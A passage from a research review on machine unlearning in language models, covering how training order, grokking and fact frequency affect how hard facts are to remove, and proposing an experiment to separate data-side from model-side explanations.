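| Third | 6.346 | 2.916 |
| Last | 0.178 | 0.378 |

Yu and colleagues call the slow forgetting in the last row a recency effect. But only the last position stands out, and the scores don't fall steadily as the refusals move later in training. The model forgot more when the refusals came third than when they came second. The pattern held for most of the other models and methods, and the two exceptions involved SimNPO on Qwen models. In the largest Qwen model, gradient ascent and NPO even made the refusals more probable when they had come last.

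A model that forgets slowly doesn't always forget less for the same amount of damage. In the table, the model that saw the refusals last forgot very little even in proportion to the damage, but the Llama model with eight billion parameters differed under NPO. When the refusals came last, its forget score was 0.68, compared with 2.2 to 3.4 in the other three versions, but its TOFU answers changed by only 0.07, compared with 0.55 to 0.78. It therefore forgot more per unit of damage than the others. A longer run might have removed the refusals with less damage, so in that case the order may have affected only the speed of unlearning.

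The researchers suggest that a model trained on the refusals last is over-trained on them because the learning rate falls toward the end of training. But they restarted the learning-rate schedule for every dataset, so the rate fell at the end of each stage. The last dataset differs from the others because no later training disturbs what the model learned from it. This could leave the model more confident in its refusals, which would slow the start of gradient ascent.

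Confidence can't be the whole explanation, though, because some of the Llama models diverged even though their predictions before unlearning were nearly identical. A theorem about a much simpler model shows how this can happen. In a linear regression with more weights than training examples, many different sets of weights fit the data equally well, and training on two datasets in opposite orders leads to different ones. Let $\Delta\theta_t$ be the difference between the two models' weights after $t$ steps of gradient ascent. If the learning rate is $\eta$ and the matrix $X_U$ contains the inputs of the $k$ forget examples, then

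$$\Delta\theta_t=\left(I+\frac{2\eta}{k}X_U^{\top}X_U\right)^{t}\Delta\theta_0$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix. The correct answers don't appear in this equation because they push both models equally and cancel out. In directions that the forget examples don't involve, the difference between the models stays the same. In the directions they do involve, it grows by some factor at every step. If the factor is 1.1, a difference of 0.01 grows to 1.17 after 50 steps. The two models' predictions eventually move so far apart that at most one of them can match the retrained reference.

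The equation isn't specific to order, since it would also amplify a difference that came from the random seed. It also doesn't predict which order will make forgetting slow, so the only evidence for the recency effect is experimental. The team repeated some of the experiments with other learning rates and another schedule, and ran four random seeds on the smaller Qwen model. The results still depended on the order, although for Llama the recency effect appeared only at the higher learning rates.

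Training order can also affect whether forgetting one wording carries over to another. In another experiment, Yu and colleagues trained a three-billion-parameter Llama model on 40 unsafe requests, each with one refusal and two differently worded replies that complied. They taught the model the three kinds of reply in separate stages, trying all six possible orders, then used gradient ascent to unlearn one of the compliant wordings. When the model had learned that wording first, the other compliant wording also became unlikely. In the other four orders, only the targeted wording did. A test that rewords its questions could therefore show that one model has forgotten something and another hasn't, even though both learned from the same examples. The experiment used only one base model and very little text, so the exact pattern may not hold elsewhere.

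### Training for longer

Training a model for longer on the same data can also change it a great deal. Some networks fit their training examples early but do poorly on new examples until much later, when their performance on them improves sharply. This is called grokking. Liang and Li (2025), in *Grokked Models Are Better Unlearners*, compared image classifiers saved before and after grokking. In their main experiment, the classifiers had to forget 15% or 50% of the photographs in two of CIFAR-10's ten classes.

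The next table shows their larger classifier's accuracy before and after unlearning the 15% forget set. Tang and Khanna also tested SCRUB. Fisher forgetting adds noise to the weights that matter most to the forget set.

| Method | Saved model | Forget set | Retain set |
|---|---|---|---|
| SCRUB | Before grokking | 86.3% → 85.4% | 79.3% → 78.5% |
| SCRUB | After grokking | 100% → 79.5% | 100% → 89.7% |
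| Gradient ascent | Before grokking | 86.3% → 75.6% | 79.3% → 75.2% |
| Gradient ascent | After grokking | 100% → 70.9% | 100% → 81.0% |
| Fisher forgetting | Before grokking | 86.3% → 83.6% | 79.3% → 77.1% |
| Fisher forgetting | After grokking | 100% → 80.4% | 100% → 99.4% |

With each method, the grokked classifier ended with lower accuracy on the forget set and higher accuracy on the retain set, so Liang and Li conclude that grokked models are easier to unlearn. But the grokked classifier also started with higher accuracy on both sets. Gradient ascent lowered its forget accuracy by 29 points and its retain accuracy by 19. Before grokking, the drops were 11 and 4, so the classifier lost less retain accuracy for each point of forget accuracy removed. On new photographs, however, the grokked classifier lost only 0.3 points, compared with 4 for the earlier one. The Fisher forgetting results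 support the paper's conclusion most clearly, because that method lowered the grokked classifier's forget accuracy by about 20 points and its retain accuracy by less than one.

Lower accuracy on the forget set isn't necessarily better. On SVHN, a set of photographs of house numbers, a classifier retrained without the forget set still classified 84% of it correctly. Gradient ascent reduced the grokked classifier's accuracy to 6% on the forget set and from 100% to 48% on the retain set. The earlier classifier fell to 12% on the forget set and from 100% to 29% on the retain set. Both lost far more than they should have, although the grokked one stayed more accurate on the retain set.

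Liang and Li trace the difference to the gradients of the forget and retain data. On CIFAR-10, the two gradients pointed in almost exactly the same direction before grokking (cosine similarity 0.999) but much less so afterward (0.426). This fits the analysis by Chen and colleagues, in which a smaller product of the two gradients means that forgetting does less damage. Another possible explanation is that grokked models sit in a flatter region of the loss, where changes to the weights do less harm. To test this, Liang and Li trained a classifier with an optimizer designed to find flat regions. After gradient ascent on SVHN, its accuracy on the retained and new images was between 41% and 47%, closer to the grokked classifier's 48% than to the pre-grokking classifier's 25% to 29%. But with a method that alternates gradient ascent and ordinary training, it did slightly worse than the pre-grokking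 classifier and far worse than the grokked one. Flatness therefore explains only part of the grokked classifier's advantage.

The grokked classifier had trained five to six times as long, so it had seen every photograph many more times, yet the photographs were not harder to forget. In the CIFAR-10 runs with gradient ascent, forgetting became harder early in training but easier after the transition. The effect of extra exposure therefore seems to depend on how training has changed the model.

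The researchers also ran an experiment on TOFU, but it compares facts within one model. Their language model, Phi-1.5, didn't show grokking as a whole, so they sorted facts by whether the model had learned them well by its twentieth pass through the data or only later. After gradient ascent on 50 question-answer pairs, extraction strength was 0.34 for facts learned early and 0.52 for facts learned late. Unlearning the late ones also made the model lose slightly more of the knowledge it was supposed to keep. The model had trained on every pair equally often, and the two groups had similar losses at the end of training. Like the easy and hard sets that Cheng and colleagues chose with CUD, these results suggest that facts with equal exposure can differ in how strongly they resist unlearning. They don't show whether the speed of learning caused the difference or whether some property of the facts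 made them both slow to learn and hard to remove.

### Whether order belongs to the data or the model

The order of training is part of the data if "data" means the whole sequence of text that the model read, but not if it means the collection of training examples and how many times each appears in it. The first meaning also includes the length of training, and it suits a theory based on frequency better. With the biographies that Krishnan and colleagues used, for example, the model read even a low-count fact 100 times. Counting those repetitions already means describing the sequence, so it would be inconsistent to treat the number of passes as data but not the order.

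Despite this classification, training order also leaves traces in the model. In *Fresh in memory*, Krasheninnikov, Turner and Krueger (2025) fine-tuned a small Llama model on six datasets, one after another. Each contained facts about different people, whose names the researchers had replaced with random strings so that the model couldn't draw on its pretraining. They then trained a simple classifier on the model's activations for some of these people and tested whether it could tell when the model had learned about the others. The classifier distinguished people in the first dataset from those in the last with more than 90% accuracy. It didn't seem to be relying simply on differences in the model's confidence.

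The trace lasted even when the researchers trained the model on all six datasets mixed together. After 30 passes, the classifier's accuracy had fallen to about 63%, compared with 50% for guessing. When they instead trained the model again on only one earlier dataset, its activations for the people in that dataset moved to the position of the most recent material. An auditor without a training log might therefore be able to recover part of the training order from the model, though she would need some examples whose place in that order she already knew.

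Krasheninnikov and colleagues didn't test unlearning, so nobody knows whether this trace is connected to the recency effect. If it is, the trace would mediate the effect of training order on resistance to unlearning. Researchers could test this by erasing the trace from the activations and checking whether recently learned material still resists unlearning.

Some of what varied in these experiments isn't data even in the broader sense. The initial weights aren't part of the text, and the masking in the Wikipedia experiment changes which weights learn from an article without changing what the article contains. A data-side explanation can reasonably include the effects of order and training length, but not those of masking.

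Together, the experiments show that training examples alone don't determine how strongly a model resists unlearning. Because the evidence is of several kinds, this conclusion doesn't depend on any single explanation of what changed inside the models. But each experiment compares how different models lose the same body of material. None ranks many individual facts by how hard they are to remove from one model and then checks whether the ranking holds in another. A change that made every fact twice as hard to remove would leave the ranking the same, so a fact's frequency in the training data could still predict which facts are hardest to remove. In Krishnan and colleagues' small models, common facts survived better than rare ones at all four model sizes, which suggests that some rankings carry over.

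## What evidence would separate the two explanations

To test the data-side explanation in its strict form, researchers could train several language models on the same text, changing only the random seed. They would then unlearn the same facts in each model and measure how much of every fact survives at a fixed cost to retained knowledge. If the training data is enough to explain resistance, the models should rank the facts in nearly the same order. Looking inside the models also shouldn't improve predictions of which facts survive. Let $S$ be the share of a fact that survives, $d$ a full description of how the training text presented it, and $m$ an internal measurement such as CUD. The strict data-side explanation then claims that

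$$\mathbb{E}[S\mid d,m]=\mathbb{E}[S\mid d]$$

If the model's internal mechanisms matter independently of the training data, facts that appeared in that data equally often and in similar contexts should still differ in how well they survive unlearning, and those differences should correlate with differences in the circuits that produce the facts. Changing how the model produces a fact, without changing the training text, should also change how much of the fact survives.

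Training affects unlearning only through the weights, so once researchers know the weights, the training record adds nothing, whichever explanation is right. It is still unclear whether a score computed from the weights captures enough of what affects unlearning.

### Reading the predictions correctly

Unlearning involves chance, so two runs on the same model won't produce identical rankings of the facts by resistance. If those rankings have a correlation of 0.8, then a correlation of 0.75 between two different models would be almost as high as it could be, and would be consistent with the strict data-side explanation. A correlation of 0.3 would count against that explanation, unless the seed had also changed the order of the training text. The order can count as data, so researchers need to vary it separately from the initial weights.

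Even close agreement between models wouldn't show that mechanisms are irrelevant, because training might build the same kind of mechanism for the same fact every time. *Don't Just "Fix it in Post"* (Biderman, Khan and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Tigges and colleagues that followed circuits through training in models of different sizes. The general mechanisms stayed consistent, but the specific neurons changed considerably. Researchers should therefore calculate a circuit score separately for each model, since the edges that mark a hard fact in one model may not mark it in another.

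A circuit score might also predict resistance to unlearning better than a count of the fact's appearances in the training data simply because the count is inaccurate, like the one Krishnan and colleagues obtained for *Othello*. The score could just reflect how often the fact really appeared. To rule this out, researchers have to set the number of appearances themselves.

*Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models* (Eichin, Mondorf and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar comparison for memorization, though not for unlearning. It studies Pythia, a family of open models, using 128 sequences from the training data for each model size. The finished model could continue half of these sequences word for word. Within both the memorized and unmemorized halves, equal numbers of sequences appeared up to five times in the data and more than five times. Early in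 the training of the one-billion-parameter model, a classifier that used only the model's loss on each sequence distinguished the two halves with 84.4% accuracy. Adding internal measurements, such as how strongly the loss reacts to changes in the weights, raised this to 90.6%. In the largest model, accuracy rose from 77.3% to 88.3%.

The internal measurements improved predictions even though the two halves had similar frequencies. But "more than five times" could mean six copies or several thousand, so the measurements may have partly reflected the number of copies. A study of unlearning could use the same kind of baseline and match the number of copies exactly.

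### When frequency works through the mechanism

Suppose repetition makes a fact harder to remove by changing its circuit. The data and the mechanism would then be links in one chain, with the circuit as the mediator. Pearl (2001), in *Direct and Indirect Effects*, gave general definitions for dividing an effect of this kind. The direct effect is what remains if the mediator stays as it would have been without the cause. Let $S(x,M_{x'})$ be the survival of a fact with frequency $x$ and the mechanism that frequency $x'$ would have produced, where 1 means frequent and 0 means rare. Then

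$$\text{total}=S(1,M_1)-S(0,M_0),\qquad \text{direct}=S(1,M_0)-S(0,M_0)$$

In a hypothetical case, 15% of a rare fact and 55% of a frequent one survive unlearning, so the total effect of frequency is 40 percentage points. If researchers could give the frequent fact the mechanism it would have had as a rare one, 23% of it would survive. The direct effect of frequency is therefore 8 points (23 minus 15), and the other 32 depend on the change in mechanism.

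Both theorists could cite this experiment. Removing the repetitions before training would lower survival by 40 points, as the data-side theorist says. An engineer with only the finished model could lower it by 32 points by changing the mechanism, as the model-side theorist says. Both claims can be true because they concern different points in the same causal chain.

The remaining 8 points are "direct" only in the sense that this part of the effect passes through features of the weights that the measured mechanism leaves out. They could also come from measurement error. Suppose the whole 40-point effect passes through the mechanism, but only 80% of the variation in the circuit score among equally frequent facts reflects real differences in the mechanism. If researchers adjust for this score with an ordinary linear regression, $40\times(1-0.8)=8$ points will still appear to be direct.

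Statistical adjustment has another limit. As *Causal Diagrams for Interference* (2014) explains, researchers generally can't separate the two effects if the cause also produces a third variable that affects both the mediator and the outcome. Confidence could be such a variable, because repetition may make a model more confident in a fact, and that confidence may both change the circuit researchers measure and slow the start of unlearning. Assigning the counts at random wouldn't solve this problem.

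### Changing the mechanism

An experiment that changes the mechanism gives stronger evidence. In the philosopher James Woodward's account of causation, X causes Y if some intervention on X would change Y. The intervention must affect Y only through X and be independent of other causes of Y. For a circuit, this means changing how the model produces a fact without changing how well the fact is memorized. *An Interventionist Approach to Mediation Analysis* (2020) also defines direct and indirect effects in terms of interventions, so that experiments could disprove claims about them.

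Calling a study "mechanistic" can hide whether anyone has run such a test. Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024), in *Mechanistic?*, connect the word's several meanings to a divide among interpretability researchers. In a narrow sense, a mechanistic explanation makes a causal claim, while in a broad sense the word covers any study of a model's internals. CUD is mechanistic in the broad sense, because its developers measured circuits without changing them.

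Real interventions only approximate Woodward's ideal. Selective gradient masking, for example, may have changed more than entanglement, as Wybitul and colleagues acknowledge. Changing the components that produce a memorized passage could also affect much more than that passage. Biderman and colleagues describe experiments by Huang and colleagues in which over half of the interventions that produced memorized tokens relied only on components for general language modeling.

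However, researchers can intervene on a mechanism during training. Biderman and colleagues also describe an experiment by Angelica Chen and colleagues, who changed when language models developed an internal representation of syntax. The experiment confirmed that the representation led to a later jump in grammatical ability. A similar experiment on unlearning would change how a model stores certain facts as it learns them, then test whether those facts become easier to remove.

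### When frequency matters more in some models

In the mediation example, frequency has a single effect of 40 points, but the effect could depend on the model. The next table shows invented survival rates for a rare and a frequent fact in two models, one where the forget and retain knowledge are separate and one where they are entangled.

| | Separated model | Entangled model |
|---|---|---|
| Rare fact | 10% | 20% |
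| Frequent fact | 15% | 60% |

Frequency raises survival by 5 points in the separated model and by 40 in the entangled one. Entanglement raises it by 10 points for the rare fact and by 45 for the frequent one. Together they raise survival from 10% to 60%, which is 35 points more than the sum of their separate effects (5 and 10). Those 35 points appear only when both are present, so there is no good reason to credit them to either one.

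We therefore can't attribute a fixed percentage of the resistance to the data. A researcher could calculate a percentage with an analysis of variance, which divides the variation in a set of results among its sources, but it would depend on which models she tested. The table below shows the result for three collections of models with the same four survival rates, assuming that half of the facts are frequent.

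| Models tested | Due to frequency | Due to entanglement | Due to the combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% separated | 16% | 60% | 24% |
| Half of each | 32% | 48% | 20% |
| 90% entangled | 78% | 16% | 6% |

Writing about genes and environment, the geneticist Richard Lewontin argued in *The analysis of variance and the analysis of causes* (1974) that dividing up variation is different from dividing up causes. If two workers both lay bricks, we can measure each one's share of a wall by counting bricks. But if one lays the bricks and the other mixes the mortar, comparing the volumes of brick and mortar doesn't tell us how much each worker contributed.

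Lewontin also warned that removing a source of variation doesn't always reduce the total variation. In the invented case with half of each kind of model, the variance of the survival rates is 392. If all the models were entangled, they would no longer differ in entanglement, but the variance would rise to 400.

He recommended studying what geneticists call the norm of reaction, which gives the outcome for each combination of genotype and environment. The table of four survival rates does this for frequency and entanglement. An engineer can use it to see what would happen if she changed either one, which she can't do with the percentages. A single figure for frequency would be enough only if the effects added together. For example, if 25% of the frequent fact survived in the entangled model, frequency would add 5 points in both models. Researchers would have to test this over a wide range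 of models, because an interaction can look small over a narrow range.

Taylor (2006), in *"The Analysis of Variance and the Analysis of Causes" Revisited*, objects that Lewontin's examples blur the difference between an effect and the measurable factor behind it. Similarly, different survival rates would show that two models differ, but researchers would still have to measure and change entanglement to show that it was responsible.

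Interaction also makes the split between direct and indirect effects ambiguous. Suppose repetition moves a fact from the separated column to the entangled one. Repetition then has a total effect of 50 points and a direct effect of 5. *Direct and Indirect Effects* (2019), which shares its title with Pearl's paper, gives his formula for the indirect effect. That formula changes the mechanism while the fact stays rare, so the indirect effect is $20-10=10$. *On Partial Identification of the Pure Direct Effect* (2015) changes the mechanism while the fact is frequent, so the indirect effect is $60-15=45$ and the two parts add up to the total. A paper that reported how much of the frequency effect was "due to the circuit" would need to state which definition it used.

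### Explaining a mechanism and erasing a fact

A circuit may explain why a fact resists unlearning without explaining why the model developed that circuit. Naomi Saphra argues in The Gradient's *Interpretability Creationism* (2023) that researchers who study only finished models can mistake a pleasing story for an explanation. A feature of a trained network may be a leftover from early training, like the human tailbone, or a side effect with no function. Biderman and colleagues, who include Saphra, mention neurons that respond only to particular classes of input. Later work found that these neurons, which had seemed a promising way to interpret networks, harmed performance and were remnants of early training.

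In a case Saphra describes from her own research, models fine-tuned with different seeds formed clusters that generalized differently, but one cluster might have contained models at an earlier stage of training. Her team checked this using copies of the models saved at several points in training. Models near the center of a cluster became more closely tied to it over time, although some others moved to the better cluster.

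The same check would be useful for CUD. The circuits behind hard facts might be an early stage that the circuits behind easy facts have already passed through. If so, the model hasn't finished learning the hard facts, and longer training might make them easier to remove.

An engineer could object that this history is of no use to her because an unlearning algorithm can act only on the present weights. Biderman and colleagues discuss a related position they call safety pragmatism, the view that developers can't wait for a deeper understanding before they reduce harm and so should rely on changes made after training. Biderman and colleagues accept that such changes are often necessary but argue that they don't lead to designs that prevent the problem.

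The engineer is right about erasing a fact from an existing model. Saphra also concedes that causal claims require interventions and that some claims about a finished model don't require its training history. But the weights alone don't explain why a certain kind of fact tends to become hard to remove, which a developer planning the next model needs to know. Training history can also help the engineer decide which of a model's many features are worth testing.

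Biderman and colleagues make a similar distinction about data attribution, the attempt to trace a model's behavior to the training examples responsible for it. Some methods estimate what would happen if developers reshuffled the data and trained again, while others estimate how much each example contributed to one particular model. For unlearning, training many models with different seeds addresses the question about training in general, and changing a circuit in one model addresses the question about that model.

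### What Hubble provides

The closest existing resource for these tests is *Hubble* (Wei, Godbole and colleagues, 2025), a set of open language models released in October 2025. The models have one or eight billion parameters and were trained on 100 or 500 billion tokens. Each combination has a standard model, trained on ordinary web text, and a "perturbed" model, trained on the same text with added passages such as book extracts, test questions and invented biographies. In most of the datasets of added passages, the researchers randomly assigned each passage to appear 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 times. They also removed web documents that matched the passages, so the counts should be accurate.

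Several other models were trained to study particular factors. Six one-billion-parameter models received the insertions only during a particular half or quarter of training. Two more, one of each size, were trained on paraphrases of the biographies and some of the test questions instead of exact copies.

A data-side theory has to account for the size of the corpus and the timing of the repetitions, as well as their number. The eight-billion-parameter model memorized passages less well when the same number of copies appeared in the larger corpus. The finished model hadn't memorized passages that were inserted only in the first quarter of training.

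Wei and colleagues also found that models memorized some details in a biography differently from others, even though every copy contained them all. But details such as an occupation, an email address and a random identification number also differ in length and in how easily a model can guess them. Those differences could explain the result, so it doesn't by itself show that equally frequent facts differ inside the model.

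One unlearning test used the eight-billion-parameter perturbed model trained on 500 billion tokens. The test texts were biographies and extracts from unpopular books, each of which had appeared 256 times in the training data. The model had to forget half of these texts and keep the other half, with Wikipedia text as the retain set. Ideally, after unlearning, the model would match the standard model on the forgotten half and the original perturbed model on everything else.

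None of the three algorithms tested, including RMU, achieved this, and all of them also damaged the half that the model was supposed to keep. A method called SatImp generally came closest. The overall pattern was similar when the half to be kept was used as the retain set, but RMU and a related method did worse.

All the forgotten passages had the same number of copies, so these results don't show whether frequency affects resistance. Wei and colleagues kept the number constant so that frequency wouldn't distort their comparison of algorithms. But the models are public, and other researchers could unlearn biographies with 16, 64 and 256 copies in separate runs. Repeating the test on the models trained on paraphrases would then compare identical copies with varied wording at the same count, although across separately trained models.

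Other questions would need new models. Hubble's list of runs doesn't include repeats with different random seeds, so it can't show whether the facts would rank in the same order in two models that differ only in seed. The experiments also don't include circuit scores or any attempt to change how a model stores a fact. The standard models are useful references, but their training data leaves out all the inserted passages, not only the ones to be forgotten.

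### A study that could separate the explanations

A new study could use eight models with about one billion parameters each, all trained on the same web text. A well-funded academic group should be able to train them, since the Hubble models, including the larger ones, took about 200,000 hours of GPU time.

Researchers would invent 4,800 people and divide them at random into two equal sets. They would train four models on biographies of one set and four on biographies of the other. Each group of four would cover every combination of two sets of initial weights and two training orders, which would separate the effects of order and initial weights. When a model unlearned people from one set, the models trained on the other set would serve as retrained references. These references would lack more people than the unlearned model had to forget, as Hubble's standard models do, but this should matter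 little if the biographies are unrelated.

Within each set of 2,400 people, the researchers would randomly assign everyone a level of each of three factors:

- **Count:** 4, 16, 64 or 256 biographies.
- **Wording:** identical copies, or different wording every time.
- **Storage:** ordinary training, masking that gives the people to be forgotten their own weights, or masking that makes them share weights with people to be kept.

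This gives 24 combinations with 100 people in each, half of them marked in advance for forgetting. Each model would train on 204,000 inserted biographies, about a quarter of the number of sequences Hubble's perturbed models trained on.

Varying the wording separately addresses a weakness in the biographies of Krishnan and colleagues, where count and variety increased together. The two kinds of masking change the mechanism in a controlled way. Both restrict which weights can learn a fact, so masking itself couldn't explain a difference between them. The researchers would still need to check that the models had learned both groups of facts equally well, because LACUNA's models memorized less when masking restricted their updates, and how much less could depend on whether facts about different people are stored in shared weights.

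Before unlearning the test facts, the researchers would record the probability each model gives every answer, the size of its gradient, and its CUD and MRD scores. The facts used for CUD's reference circuits would have to come from people outside the test. The researchers would then publish their predictions so that they couldn't choose the most successful score afterward.

The team would divide the people into 48 groups of 25 and unlearn each group from a fresh copy of the trained model, using the same groups in every model trained on text about them. They would run each group at several unlearning strengths, to compare how well the facts survived when damage to retained knowledge was equal. Repeating some runs with new unlearning seeds would show how closely two rankings could agree. After unlearning, the team would reword the questions and test whether further training brought the facts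 back. Giving the reference models the same further training would show how much of any recovery came from learning to guess.

The researchers would first predict survival from count, wording and order, for people whose results hadn't been used to build the prediction. They would then add the simple measures of probability and gradient size, followed by the circuit scores, and check whether each addition improved the prediction. For the two kinds of masking, they would report survival separately at every count, as in the invented table, instead of assigning each cause a share.

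Such a study would leave out facts that a model can infer from other text, as it often can with a capital city. To include such facts, the researchers could add people whose details follow from other passages, and use the reference models to measure how often models infer those details.

The table lists some possible results and the conclusion that each would permit for the models and algorithms in the study.

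| Result | Permitted conclusion |
|---|---|
| Different models rank the facts as consistently as repeated runs on one model do, and internal scores don't improve predictions. | The measured properties of the data are enough to predict resistance, although mechanisms may still transmit their effect. |
| Different models rank the facts alike, but internal scores improve predictions. | The facts probably differ in some property of the data that the researchers didn't measure, and training turns it into a similar mechanism each time. |
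| Rankings change with the training order but not with the initial weights. | Resistance depends on the data as a sequence, so its contents and counts are not enough. |
| Rankings change with the initial weights, and each model's internal scores predict its own ranking. | The strict data-side explanation is wrong. Facts with the same training record can differ because of how a model encodes them. |
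| Rankings change with the initial weights, but internal scores don't predict them. | The model matters, but these scores miss the relevant differences. |
| Sharing weights with retained facts raises survival equally at every count. | Frequency and mechanism both matter, and their effects add together. |
| Sharing weights raises survival much more for frequent facts. | Frequency and mechanism interact, so no fixed share of resistance belongs to either. |
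| Higher counts change the circuits in ordinary training, and frequency matters much less when masking fixes where the facts are stored. | Frequency probably works partly through the mechanism. |
| Sharing weights changes the circuits but not survival. | Those changes in the circuits don't cause resistance, even if they help to predict it. |
| Differences between facts disappear at equal damage to retained knowledge. | The unlearning procedure made some facts look more resistant than others. |
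| Differences disappear after subtracting the reference models' scores. | The models inferred or guessed the facts that seemed to survive. |
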